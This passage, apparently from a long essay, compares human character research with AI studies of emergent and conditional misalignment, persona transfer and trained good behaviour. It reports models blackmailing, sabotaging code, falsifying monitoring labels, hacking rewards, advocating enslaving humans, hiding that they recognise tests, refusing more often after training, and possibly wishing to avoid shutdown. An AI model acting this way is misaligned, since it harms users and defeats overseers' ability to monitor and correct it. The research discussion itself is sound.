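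The advice set raises a similar doubt. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as with no additional training. The unrevised answers also gave advice about moral dilemmas and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so training on discussions of ethics was evidently not enough to improve behaviour much. To isolate the effect of reasons, Kutasov and colleagues could delete the explanations from their best answers and train another copy of the model on what remains.

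Their comparison resembles a classroom trial in which some pupils only practise honesty and others also discuss the reasons for it. Hoffman and Annas would both expect honesty to spread further among the pupils who discussed it, but the human evidence is too limited to say whether they are right. The result for models may not settle the question either. A model that has learned to explain its choices will often write down its reasons just before it acts, and those words influence the action. Many of the children who condemned Helen's cheating knew it was wrong, but nothing prompted them to say so again when they were tempted themselves.

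Stories also worked better on the models than most of the moral stories did on children. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, along with documents about Anthropic's constitution. In the best case, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The models had no story in front of them during the test, whereas the children heard about George Washington just before the crucial question, so a lasting change in disposition is more plausible in the models. But the researchers are unsure what the stories need to contain. They believe it matters that many showed good psychological health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough.

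All these tests cover a few temptations that the company already knew about. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Models have continued to misbehave in other ways. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI systems.

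## Why might one good behaviour bring others with it?

Rewarding good conduct in health conversations made one of OpenAI's models cheat less on impossible coding tasks, though the tasks look nothing alike. To predict when this will happen again, we need some idea of what connects one kind of good conduct with another. Philosophers have long asked this about people, and Aristotle answered that nobody can have one virtue of character without having all of them.

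### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle thought that a virtue involves judgement as well as habit. Someone who stands firm whether or not the danger is worth facing is reckless rather than brave. Knowing which dangers are worth facing takes *practical wisdom*, the ability to choose well in any circumstances. Every virtue depends on this same ability. A soldier deciding whether to fight to the death has to know whether the cause is just, so he can't judge well about courage if he judges badly about justice. Aristotle therefore held that each virtue requires practical wisdom, and that anyone with practical wisdom has every virtue.

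Suppose a classmate shows Mara a drawing he has worked on all week, and she tells him in front of everyone that it is ugly. We might call her honest but unkind. An Aristotelian could say that her honesty is incomplete too, because a fully honest person knows which truths need saying and when.

In *Character and Consistency*, Doris traces the argument to the assumptions that virtue reliably leads to right conduct and that moral considerations depend on one another. Both are open to doubt. A good person may do wrong out of a real virtue, as when she loyally carries out a bad person's orders. A simple foot soldier may be truly brave while knowing nothing about justice.

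The philosopher John McDowell goes further than Aristotle and treats the virtues as a single sensitivity to what matters, which we call by different names on different occasions. Neera Badhwar makes a weaker claim, that virtues go together only within one area of life. For example, a scholar needs both diligence and honesty to do good research, but may show neither in her teaching. Doris thinks even this is too strong, because a queen who says that her starving subjects should eat cake is frank but shows no compassion in the same area of life.

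On a third version, which Doris takes from Richard Kraut, having one virtue rules out vices but doesn't bring other virtues with it. A brave person might then have little compassion, but he couldn't be cruel. Doris replies that courage obviously rules out cowardice, but that it is hard to see why it should rule out an unrelated vice such as stinginess.

These claims imply different things about a trained model. On Aristotle's view, a model that still deceives people in coding tasks has no virtues, however well it behaves in medical conversations. On Badhwar's view, a model that has become honest in medical conversations should also be compassionate in them, but its behaviour in coding tasks needn't improve. On Kraut's view, honesty should remove the model's worst conduct elsewhere without making it especially generous or kind.

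### Do good traits go together in people?

Evaluative integration is weaker than any of these claims because it concerns only probabilities. Doris rejects it mainly because of the same evidence that led him to reject consistency. A seminary student who would have stopped for a sick man when he had time, but walked past him when late, has both a good local trait and a bad one. Doris thinks such mixtures are common even within one area of life.

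The experiments on helping can't show whether honest people are kinder than others, because that requires measuring honesty and kindness in the same people. Doris also sets no minimum for how strong the connection between good traits must be. If honest children were slightly more helpful than other children, with a correlation of 0.1, evaluative integration would be true as he words it but almost useless to a teacher.

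Personality questionnaires offer some indirect evidence. The HEXACO model groups traits by which descriptions of people tend to go together. Honesty-Humility is one dimension, while patience and forgiveness belong to another and diligence to a third. This suggests that good traits form a few loose clusters instead of a single one. But people who want to look good may claim several virtues at once, which would make those virtues seem more closely related than they are.

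Cohn and Maréchal found that pupils who cheated in a game also behaved worse at school. So some faults do go together in people, but the finding doesn't show that dishonest pupils are also, for example, crueller.

### The model that learned to write insecure code

The best evidence that traits cluster in language models concerns bad traits. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made emergent misalignment widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning. When given new programming requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

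The researchers then asked the trained model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, while the trained model gave them 20% of the time. In some of its answers, the trained model said that AI systems should enslave humans, gave plainly illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker recent models showed almost no effect.

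For comparison, the researchers also trained models on *secure* code. These did not go bad in this way, so practice at programming wasn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also didn't go bad when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, so the flawed code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal.

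They also trained models to comply with harmful requests, for comparison. Those models complied, but didn't show the same wide range of bad behaviour as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm, yet volunteered malicious ideas in reply to innocent questions. This counts against the simple explanation that fine-tuning had removed the model's safety training. It also suggests that the bad traits clustered only partly, because a thoroughly malicious assistant would presumably help a malicious user.

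Only one in five of GPT-4o's answers was misaligned, even on questions the researchers had selected, and Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But the effect doesn't depend on code. Other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

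### What sort of character would do this?

The persona account explains these results by what the training examples imply about the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training. Fine-tuning then makes certain answers more likely, and it can do this by making the Assistant more like a character who would give those answers. Such characters have other traits in the text the model learned from, so the Assistant acquires those as well. For example, someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to lie and to wish people harm.

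An example with invented numbers shows why the change might be broad. Suppose the Assistant can have only three kinds of character, and we start out almost certain that it is helpful. We then see it write two flawed programs and update our beliefs using the rules of probability.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing a flawed program | Probability after two flawed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
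| Helpful about everything | 98.9% | 1% | 3% |
| Malicious about everything | 1% | 50% | 88% |
| Malicious only about Python code | 0.1% | 50% | 9% |

More flawed programs would soon rule out the helpful character. But they would not change the ten-to-one ratio between the two malicious characters, because both write flawed programs equally often. That ratio depends on how common each character seemed before we saw any code.

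Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that an assistant that sabotages Python code but is helpful and honest about everything else would have a "very weird personality". He thinks the pre-training text would contain nobody like that, and that a generally bad character is easier for the model to find. Evans adds that researchers don't have a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours without generalising them.

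The calculation is only an analogy. Training adjusts a model's parameters, and the result need not follow the rules of probability. If GPT-4o had become 88% likely to portray a malicious character, we might have expected it to misbehave in more than a fifth of its answers.

The account also has to explain why the model became malicious when careless programmers are far more common than saboteurs. Part of the answer may be that all 6,000 programs were flawed. A careless programmer who leaves a flaw in half of her programs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of writing twenty flawed programs in a row. But a programmer who had never heard of security could write a flawed program every time. Perhaps the model ended up with a mixture of the saboteur and the ignorant programmer, which would help explain why most of its answers were harmless.

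Supplying insecure code is no longer a sign of bad character when the user asks for it, so the account correctly predicts that the effects of this training won't spread to other behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches her to act, whereas praising her for real bullying teaches her to bully.

### Evidence from inside the model and from stories

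OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of such a character in GPT-4o's internal activity. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, the same feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. When the researchers strengthened it in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers almost entirely, while one trained on bad legal information improved less.

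This is good evidence that fine-tuning drew on something the model had already learned from text about people. A reasoning model in the same research sometimes wrote, before answering, that it had a "bad boy persona". That is weaker evidence, because the model did this only occasionally and its description of itself may be wrong.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, which said nothing directly about the Assistant. The characters' traits and behaviours could still transfer to the Assistant. One such behaviour was talking about crows under certain conditions, a habit of the helpful and friendly characters in the stories. This habit has no moral connection with helpfulness, so the obvious link between the characters and the Assistant is that both are helpful and friendly.

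Evans also describes to Qureshi an experiment in which his team fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as answers to harmless questions about, for example, his favourite soup and composer. No single fact identified him, since many people like Wagner, but together they fitted only him. The team left out anything political. After this training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, named Hitler's mother as its own, and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. A similar experiment worked with American presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in the training text.

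A habit that spreads to similar situations can't easily explain this, because the examples contained no bad conduct to spread. A taste in soup and an ambition to expand Germany are connected only through the man who had both. The experiment therefore strongly supports the idea that a model can infer which character it is meant to be and then produce that character's other traits.

The Hitler experiment provides less evidence about whether bad traits generally go together. The model's pre-training data contained a great deal about Hitler, from which it could infer his politics. Insecure code isn't associated with any particular person, so the model has to rely on associations with the kind of people who tend to write it. The experiment doesn't show how reliable those associations are.

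Some results fit the persona account poorly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as expected, but the most upvoted answers also caused some. A good answer about chemistry seems unlikely to suggest a bad character. The fine-tuning may instead have overwritten some of the models' earlier safety training, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues also raise. If so, even narrow training on good examples can do some damage.

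### Are characters in text more consistent than real people?

If a model learns its characters from text, how text portrays people may matter more than how they really are. Writers may well make people look more consistent than they are. This is a plausible inference, not an established finding.

People greatly overestimate how well honesty in one situation predicts honesty in another, and writers presumably do too. A novelist who shows a man cheating at cards may later have him lie to his wife, and readers will find the character convincing. Obituaries and news reports also have little room to mention that a swindler once handed in a lost wallet.

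A short character description probably makes a model more likely to fill in the rest with stereotypes. *alignment fine tuning is character writing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes giving a model a 300-word description of a half-French character and asking it to reply as her. The first reply mentioned wine and cheese for no apparent reason. The post attributes this to the short description, since anybody with so little to go on would fall back on "crude stereotypes". The traits in a stereotype go together more closely in our imagination than in life. If developers describe the Assistant only briefly, or train it on a narrow set of examples, the model may fill the gaps in the same way.

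The way a model learns could also favour consistent characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out someone's persona makes their text easier to predict, so learning these stable features helps the model predict text. The same person may still write formally at work and casually to friends. As in Mischel and Shoda's if-then profiles, the person and the situation together predict behaviour.

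But good novelists also write characters who are upright in public and unfaithful at home, and novels and obituaries are only part of what models are trained on. Forum posts and emails come from real people and may record their inconsistencies accurately. A model may still miss many of these, because the training data may not show that the patient adviser on a gardening forum is the same person as the bully on a political one.

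The Assistant may also be less unified than the characters it comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training could assemble it from fragments of many speakers' personas, leaving it "a patchwork of existing behaviors". The insecure-code model looks more like a patchwork than a coherent villain, because it praised Nazis but usually refused to help with explicit harm.

Researchers could test the inference by having a pre-trained model finish many stories in which a character either cheats at cards or plays fairly, and counting how often that character goes on to lie to his wife. If cheating predicted lying much more strongly in the stories than it does in real life, the model's characters would be more consistent than real people. The weak correlations that Hartshorne and May found would then underestimate how far the effects of narrow training can spread in a model.

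### Distance from the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to prompts that the model already represents in a similar way, and fades as that similarity decreases. They reject the idea that the model becomes a generally evil character.

To measure this distance, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning. Each prompt produces a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. They averaged the arrows for the training prompts and compared the arrow for each test prompt with that average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

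They did this in 12 combinations of model and training data, with 822 test prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just due to some prompts always getting worse answers.

The −0.73 correlation seems to describe groups of prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Epstein showed that people's average behaviour is easier to predict than their single acts. The researchers also reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, though it appeared at many others. Zhang and colleagues predicted later scores for individual questions, also using the model's activity before the harmful training, and accounted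 for 20–50% of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.7, so distance or something like it clearly matters, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

The form of the examples matters as well. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content. Across the models and datasets they tested, using code instead of ordinary conversation reduced the misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Betley and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a model on number sequences written by another model that was told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The trained model's answers were worst when the researchers formatted their questions like the training examples.

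Other researchers had reported that models trained on different bad examples all changed in much the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found this only when the examples had a similar form. In a model called Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were close, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If all bad conduct came from a single villainous persona in the model, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

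Li and colleagues also instructed some models to be evil. On average, these models' answers were about equally evil at any distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil persona. But the correlation between distance and evil under this instruction varied widely between models, from +0.69 in one to −0.66 in Olmo, where it was as strong as after harmful training.

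An explicit instruction to be evil is also much clearer than a few thousand flawed programs. A defender of the persona account could say that the programs made the model assign more probability to a malicious Assistant mainly in contexts that resembled programming. That would explain the effect of distance, though the account didn't predict it.

Distance doesn't easily explain some of the other results. Requests for deliberately insecure code are still programming requests, so innocent questions about ruling the world should be roughly as far from them as from the requests in the main experiment. Yet the effect of training on them didn't spread. Distance may help us predict where a change in conduct will show up, but we also need to know what the model learned from the examples, and the idea of character seems more useful for that.

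### What should we expect from training on good behaviour?

The distance account resembles the first of Burton's two routes, in which honesty spreads between similar situations. It improves on Thorndike's theory of identical elements, which gave no rule for deciding what two tasks have in common, because researchers can measure distance before training and so make a falsifiable prediction. The persona account is closer to Burton's second route, in which a word such as "cheating" connects situations that look different. But Burton's child has to apply the word to her own conduct when she is tempted, while a model that has taken on an honest character might never need to do so.

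If distance matters, training a model to be honest in health conversations should help most with similar requests for advice, perhaps about money or law, and least with programming. Del Pinal and colleagues' virtuous model fits this prediction well, since it learned to refuse harassment and then did much better on misinformation than on chemical weapons. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-trained model seems to count against it, because that model improved greatly on impossible coding tasks. But tasks that look different to us may be close together inside a model, so we would need to know how the model represents them before drawing that conclusion.

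On the persona account, the effect depends on how much the examples reveal about character, which is Doris's point about diagnostic situations applied to training. Many good examples reveal very little. Suppose an honest assistant answers a routine medical question correctly 99% of the time, and a dishonest one 90% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is honest by only 1.1. Now suppose the assistant has made an embarrassing mistake that nobody else has noticed, and that an honest assistant would admit it 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10%. An admission multiplies the odds by nine, as much as about 23 correct routine answers.

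The most successful training so far seems to have used revealing examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose conversations in which good conduct required more than ordinary helpfulness. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results when the model explained why a temptation was wrong than when it only resisted it. An Aristotelian would expect this, since explaining a choice exercises the judgement that all the virtues share.

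Narrow good training can undo narrow bad training. OpenAI fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero. But the original GPT-4o had been through extensive safety training, so the 120 examples may only have restored the character it had before. We can't conclude that they would give a good character to a model that never had one.

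Evans told Qureshi that he expects good behaviour to spread from narrow training much as bad behaviour does. He also pointed out that developers need far more from good behaviour, because almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas they want one specific kind of good conduct with almost no exceptions. Aristotle made a similar observation about people, quoting a line of verse: we are good in one way but bad in many.

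Even a good human character might not be the one that developers want. Marks and colleagues list traits that would suit an AI system but seldom appear in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off, being modified or having no lasting memory. Honest and courageous people in stories usually want to stay alive. If training in honesty makes a model more like them, it may also bring that wish, and developers would have to separately teach the model to accept being switched off.

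## When does trained character stay tied to its context?

Narrow training can change how a model behaves on many subjects and still leave it with a trait that appears only in one context. Such a model might be truthful and considerate in nearly every conversation but give malicious advice when boats come up. The fault would be stable across conversations about boats, but anyone who never mentioned boats would think the model had a good character.

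Ordinary tests would probably miss this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of conversations about boats, and boats come up in one conversation in 500. A test of 1,000 varied questions would include about two on boats, and the model would most likely answer both well. Yet over a million conversations, it would misbehave in about 400. Harder questions wouldn't help either. Doris wants to judge people by their conduct in unfavourable situations, but a conversation about boats involves no particular temptation.

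### Poisoned fish

Owain Evans's group built a model much like this in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes. In one version, 80% were normal recipes for dishes without fish, such as pierogi. The other 20% were for fish or seafood, and each included something dangerous. One recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, which are poisonous.

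The researchers then asked the models eight questions that weren't about recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. These are GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers for three of them:

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
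| Choosing historical guests for a dinner (a seafood dinner) | 0% | 1.4% |

Evans told Qureshi that an answer about the maritime industry might suggest stealing cargo from ships. But most answers about the sea were still harmless, so Qureshi's description of the model as misaligned "whenever prompts mentioned the sea" is too strong. Misaligned answers also appeared on other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues' detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous, although they write that such questions never produced any.

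We could describe this model with an if-then statement like Mischel and Shoda's: if the sea comes up, it sometimes gives malicious advice; otherwise, it helps. As with the children at the summer camp, averaging all its answers would hide this pattern. A fear of disappointing people could explain Mara's profile, but the model connects the sea with malice only because its training recipes did.

Researchers may also misidentify the condition. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, which gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions and 17.8% of questions that mentioned the sea. A sentence about cooking raised the rate to 25.3%. Other features therefore affected this model's answers too, perhaps more than the sea did.

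The model learned from the recipes to poison seafood, but it also gave other kinds of bad advice when the sea came up. These vices mostly stayed within one area, which would fit Badhwar's view of the virtues.

### Can good examples remove the fault?

In practice, harmful examples are most likely to slip into a much larger amount of good data, so developers need to know whether the good data cancels them out. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to write the answer inside a code template.

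| Training | Misaligned, no template | Misaligned, with template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

Diluting the bad examples seems to fix the models, but the bad behavior returns when the template appears. Retraining on good conversations afterwards worked far better. The remaining rate of 0.41% could still harm many people if a popular product had the same fault, but it is only about a fiftieth of GPT-4o's rate after training on the 20% mixture.

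The group also re-examined training in which users ask for the insecure code for an innocent reason, such as teaching a class. After this training, GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers surrounded the questions with similar wording about preparing materials for a class, its rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

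Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from Anthropic, in which a model had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like conversations removed the model's other misbehaviour from chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent, which a developer who tested only conversations would have missed.

Mai and Kaczér offer an explanation for such failures. Suppose legal problems appear in training only with bad answers, while all the good answers are about other subjects. The model can then learn to answer badly whenever a legal problem is mentioned, and adding more good answers about other subjects would not correct this.

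To test this, they trained models on bad security, legal or medical advice and mixed in some good examples. For some models, they replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, adding an irrelevant sentence to each copied question but keeping the same answer. In one copy, a user complains about security alerts on a laptop, then asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. Some of these questions included a "cue", a sentence about the user's situation that relates to the subject of the bad advice.

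| Good examples | Cue in test? | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Unaltered | Yes | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half with sentences from everyday chat | Yes | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half with sentences from the harmful set | Yes | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Repeating the good examples without adding sentences did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it comes from one small model. The result also fits Hartshorne and May's advice that children should practise honesty in the situations that tempt them.

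But even the best method did not give the models a good character. When users asked directly for advice on the harmful subject, the models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time, as the researchers intended. The added sentences only made a trait that was already local, in Doris's terms, more local. Any mention of the law could previously set off the fault, but now it mostly affected requests for legal advice.

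### The Terminator in 1984

A model can also learn a link between context and behavior before fine-tuning begins. Betley, Cocola and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2025 work on "weird generalization", using a character from the Terminator films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a robot programmed to be malevolent in the first film, set in 1984, and one programmed to be benevolent in the sequels.

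The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals like those of the Terminator in the later films. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals. The training examples contained neither that year nor any malevolent goals.

Good conduct in training did not establish a single character because the examples fitted at least two, one who is benevolent in every year and the Terminator, who is benevolent in the sequels but not in 1984. More examples of the same kind could not have ruled out the Terminator, and any details that sounded like him would have made him the better fit. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to include examples of good conduct in 1984.

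The persona account usually predicts broad effects. In another experiment, the same group trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of giving 19th-century names for birds. Afterwards, its answers put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. As with insecure code, the researchers suggest that the pre-training text contains no character with the narrower trait, someone who belongs to the 19th century only when asked about birds. The Terminator is different because his conduct in the text does depend on the year. This suggests that training a model on a character's good side may also teach it the conditions under which that character behaves badly.

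The Terminator is an unusually convenient example because the films give him two opposite sets of goals. The experiment shows that this kind of reversal can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens when developers train an assistant to be honest or kind. The researchers also say they have no general theory for predicting such effects.

### What keeps a habit in one context?

Developers often begin every training conversation with the same *system prompt*, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. The researchers taught two small models four habits under 15 prompts, which produced 120 models. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, praising users' wrong answers and exploiting flaws in coding tests.

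Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from what it was with no added system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed tied to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

They then tested whether making a model behave more like its default under a prompt would help habits learned under that prompt spread to others. They first trained a model to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to exploit coding tests under that prompt. Without the first step, the habit was 18.5 percentage points more common under the Mentor prompt than under others, but adding that step eliminated the difference. This experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlations alone.

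Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona influences every role it plays, though each special role can also have its own habits. If they are right, good conduct trained into the default Assistant should spread further than good conduct trained into a special role. But most of the habits they studied were quirks or faults, and their contexts were all fixed system prompts, so we can't assume that honesty would spread the same way from giving medical advice to writing code.

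*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often an unsafe or sycophantic persona appeared in the trained domain helped predict how often it appeared in other domains, even for models left out of the calculation. Accuracy varied by model and domain, so a developer would still need to test the new domains.

Good behaviour can spread too widely. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learn good behaviour in one context and misbehave by repeating it in another that looks similar. Similarly, a child who has learned to answer adults' questions fully might tell a stranger where her parents hide the spare key. She also needs what Aristotle called practical wisdom to know when the habit applies.

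### Does trained good conduct survive pressure?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their training in beneficial behaviour made good conduct harder to override. Before each conversation, they instructed the model to adopt a persona. One persona gave inaccurate and overconfident medical guidance, another gave responses about mental health that OpenAI's rules disallow, and a third gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

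| Persona in the instruction | Standard model | Model trained in beneficial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Under the harmful medical persona, the standard model's score fell by 0.251, to little more than a third of its original value, while the trained model's fell by 0.119, to about three-quarters of its original value. Both improved by about the same amount under the helpful persona, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

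This is good evidence that the trained conduct was more than a surface habit that any instruction could remove. But the model was trained on good behaviour in health conversations, and all five evaluations were also about health, so the results don't show that its honesty about code or money would hold up equally well. The trained model also refused more often in general, and refusing to play a bad doctor would protect its score without requiring good medical judgement.

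The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the model trained in beneficial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

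Both models became much worse at health advice, but the damage spread less to other areas in the model trained in beneficial behaviour.

We can't tell whether the training in beneficial behaviour caused this. The comparison was with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, rather than the standard model from the persona tests. Perhaps any long period of reinforcement learning makes a model's conduct harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. To isolate the cause, they could give the standard model the same harmful fine-tuning.

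In the work on conditional misalignment, Mai and Kaczér's model also seemed mostly well behaved after training on bad medical advice with good examples mixed in, until a question mentioned a medical matter. The trained model's losses outside health might likewise be smaller only because those questions didn't mention a medical matter. Researchers could check by adding an irrelevant sentence about an illness to the questions on other subjects.

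### Which human pressures do models face?

Of the kinds of pressure used in the human experiments, slight cues have the clearest counterpart in models. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. An irrelevant story or a mention of fishing can similarly change a model's answers. But lawnmower noise would probably irritate most people, whereas a mention of fishing may affect only a model with a particular training history. Developers therefore can't assume that a list of dangerous cues for one model will apply to another.

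Authority also has a counterpart for models, which receive instructions from developers, businesses and users. One of Zhao and colleagues' small models refused every harmful request in their test, but accepted 76.1% of them when the system prompt told it to comply. This resembles the obedience of Milgram's participants, but developers deliberately train models to follow instructions, so the fault lies in obeying the wrong ones. Instructions can also restrain a bad model. After training made the same model accept every harmful request, it accepted only 26.2% when the prompt told it to refuse.

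Direct attempts to repeat Milgram's experiment are less informative. *PAVE* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which models playing participants gave increasingly severe shocks, as people had. Their pre-training data probably included accounts of Milgram's work, so the models may only have continued a familiar story. Giving an agent a harmful order during its ordinary work would be a better test.

The temptation to cheat when nobody is watching has only a partial counterpart in models. A model that cheats on a task gains nothing comparable to a dime that a child can take and spend. Training can still leave the model with a habit of seeking high scores. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning still cheated in 53.6% of its responses when instructed not to in the prompt. It behaved as if it were tempted, but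 the experiment doesn't show that it wanted anything.

The children also knew when the teacher had left the room, while a model has to infer whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

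*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how much this recognition changes what models do. In some experiments, reasoning about being tested made models act covertly less often or refuse more requests. In others, adding or removing such reasoning had little effect on the answers of openly available models. Where recognition does improve behaviour, good test results say less about how a model will behave when it does not think it is being tested.

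Other human pressures have no obvious counterpart in a model talking to a single user. The model isn't late for an appointment, as the seminary students were, and we have no good reason to think it fears looking foolish in front of a calm stranger. An agent that has a deadline or works alongside other agents might face pressures closer to these, but researchers would have to test that directly.

The experiments on helping and obedience changed people's circumstances for a few minutes, not their dispositions, so they have no counterpart to harmful fine-tuning. The nearest human case is long exposure to bad company, such as Mara's move to a class where nearly everyone cheats. A person who resisted Milgram's experimenter for one afternoon might still change over two years in such a class. Similarly, a model that resists a harmful instruction may not resist harmful training, so developers need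 to test its resistance to both.
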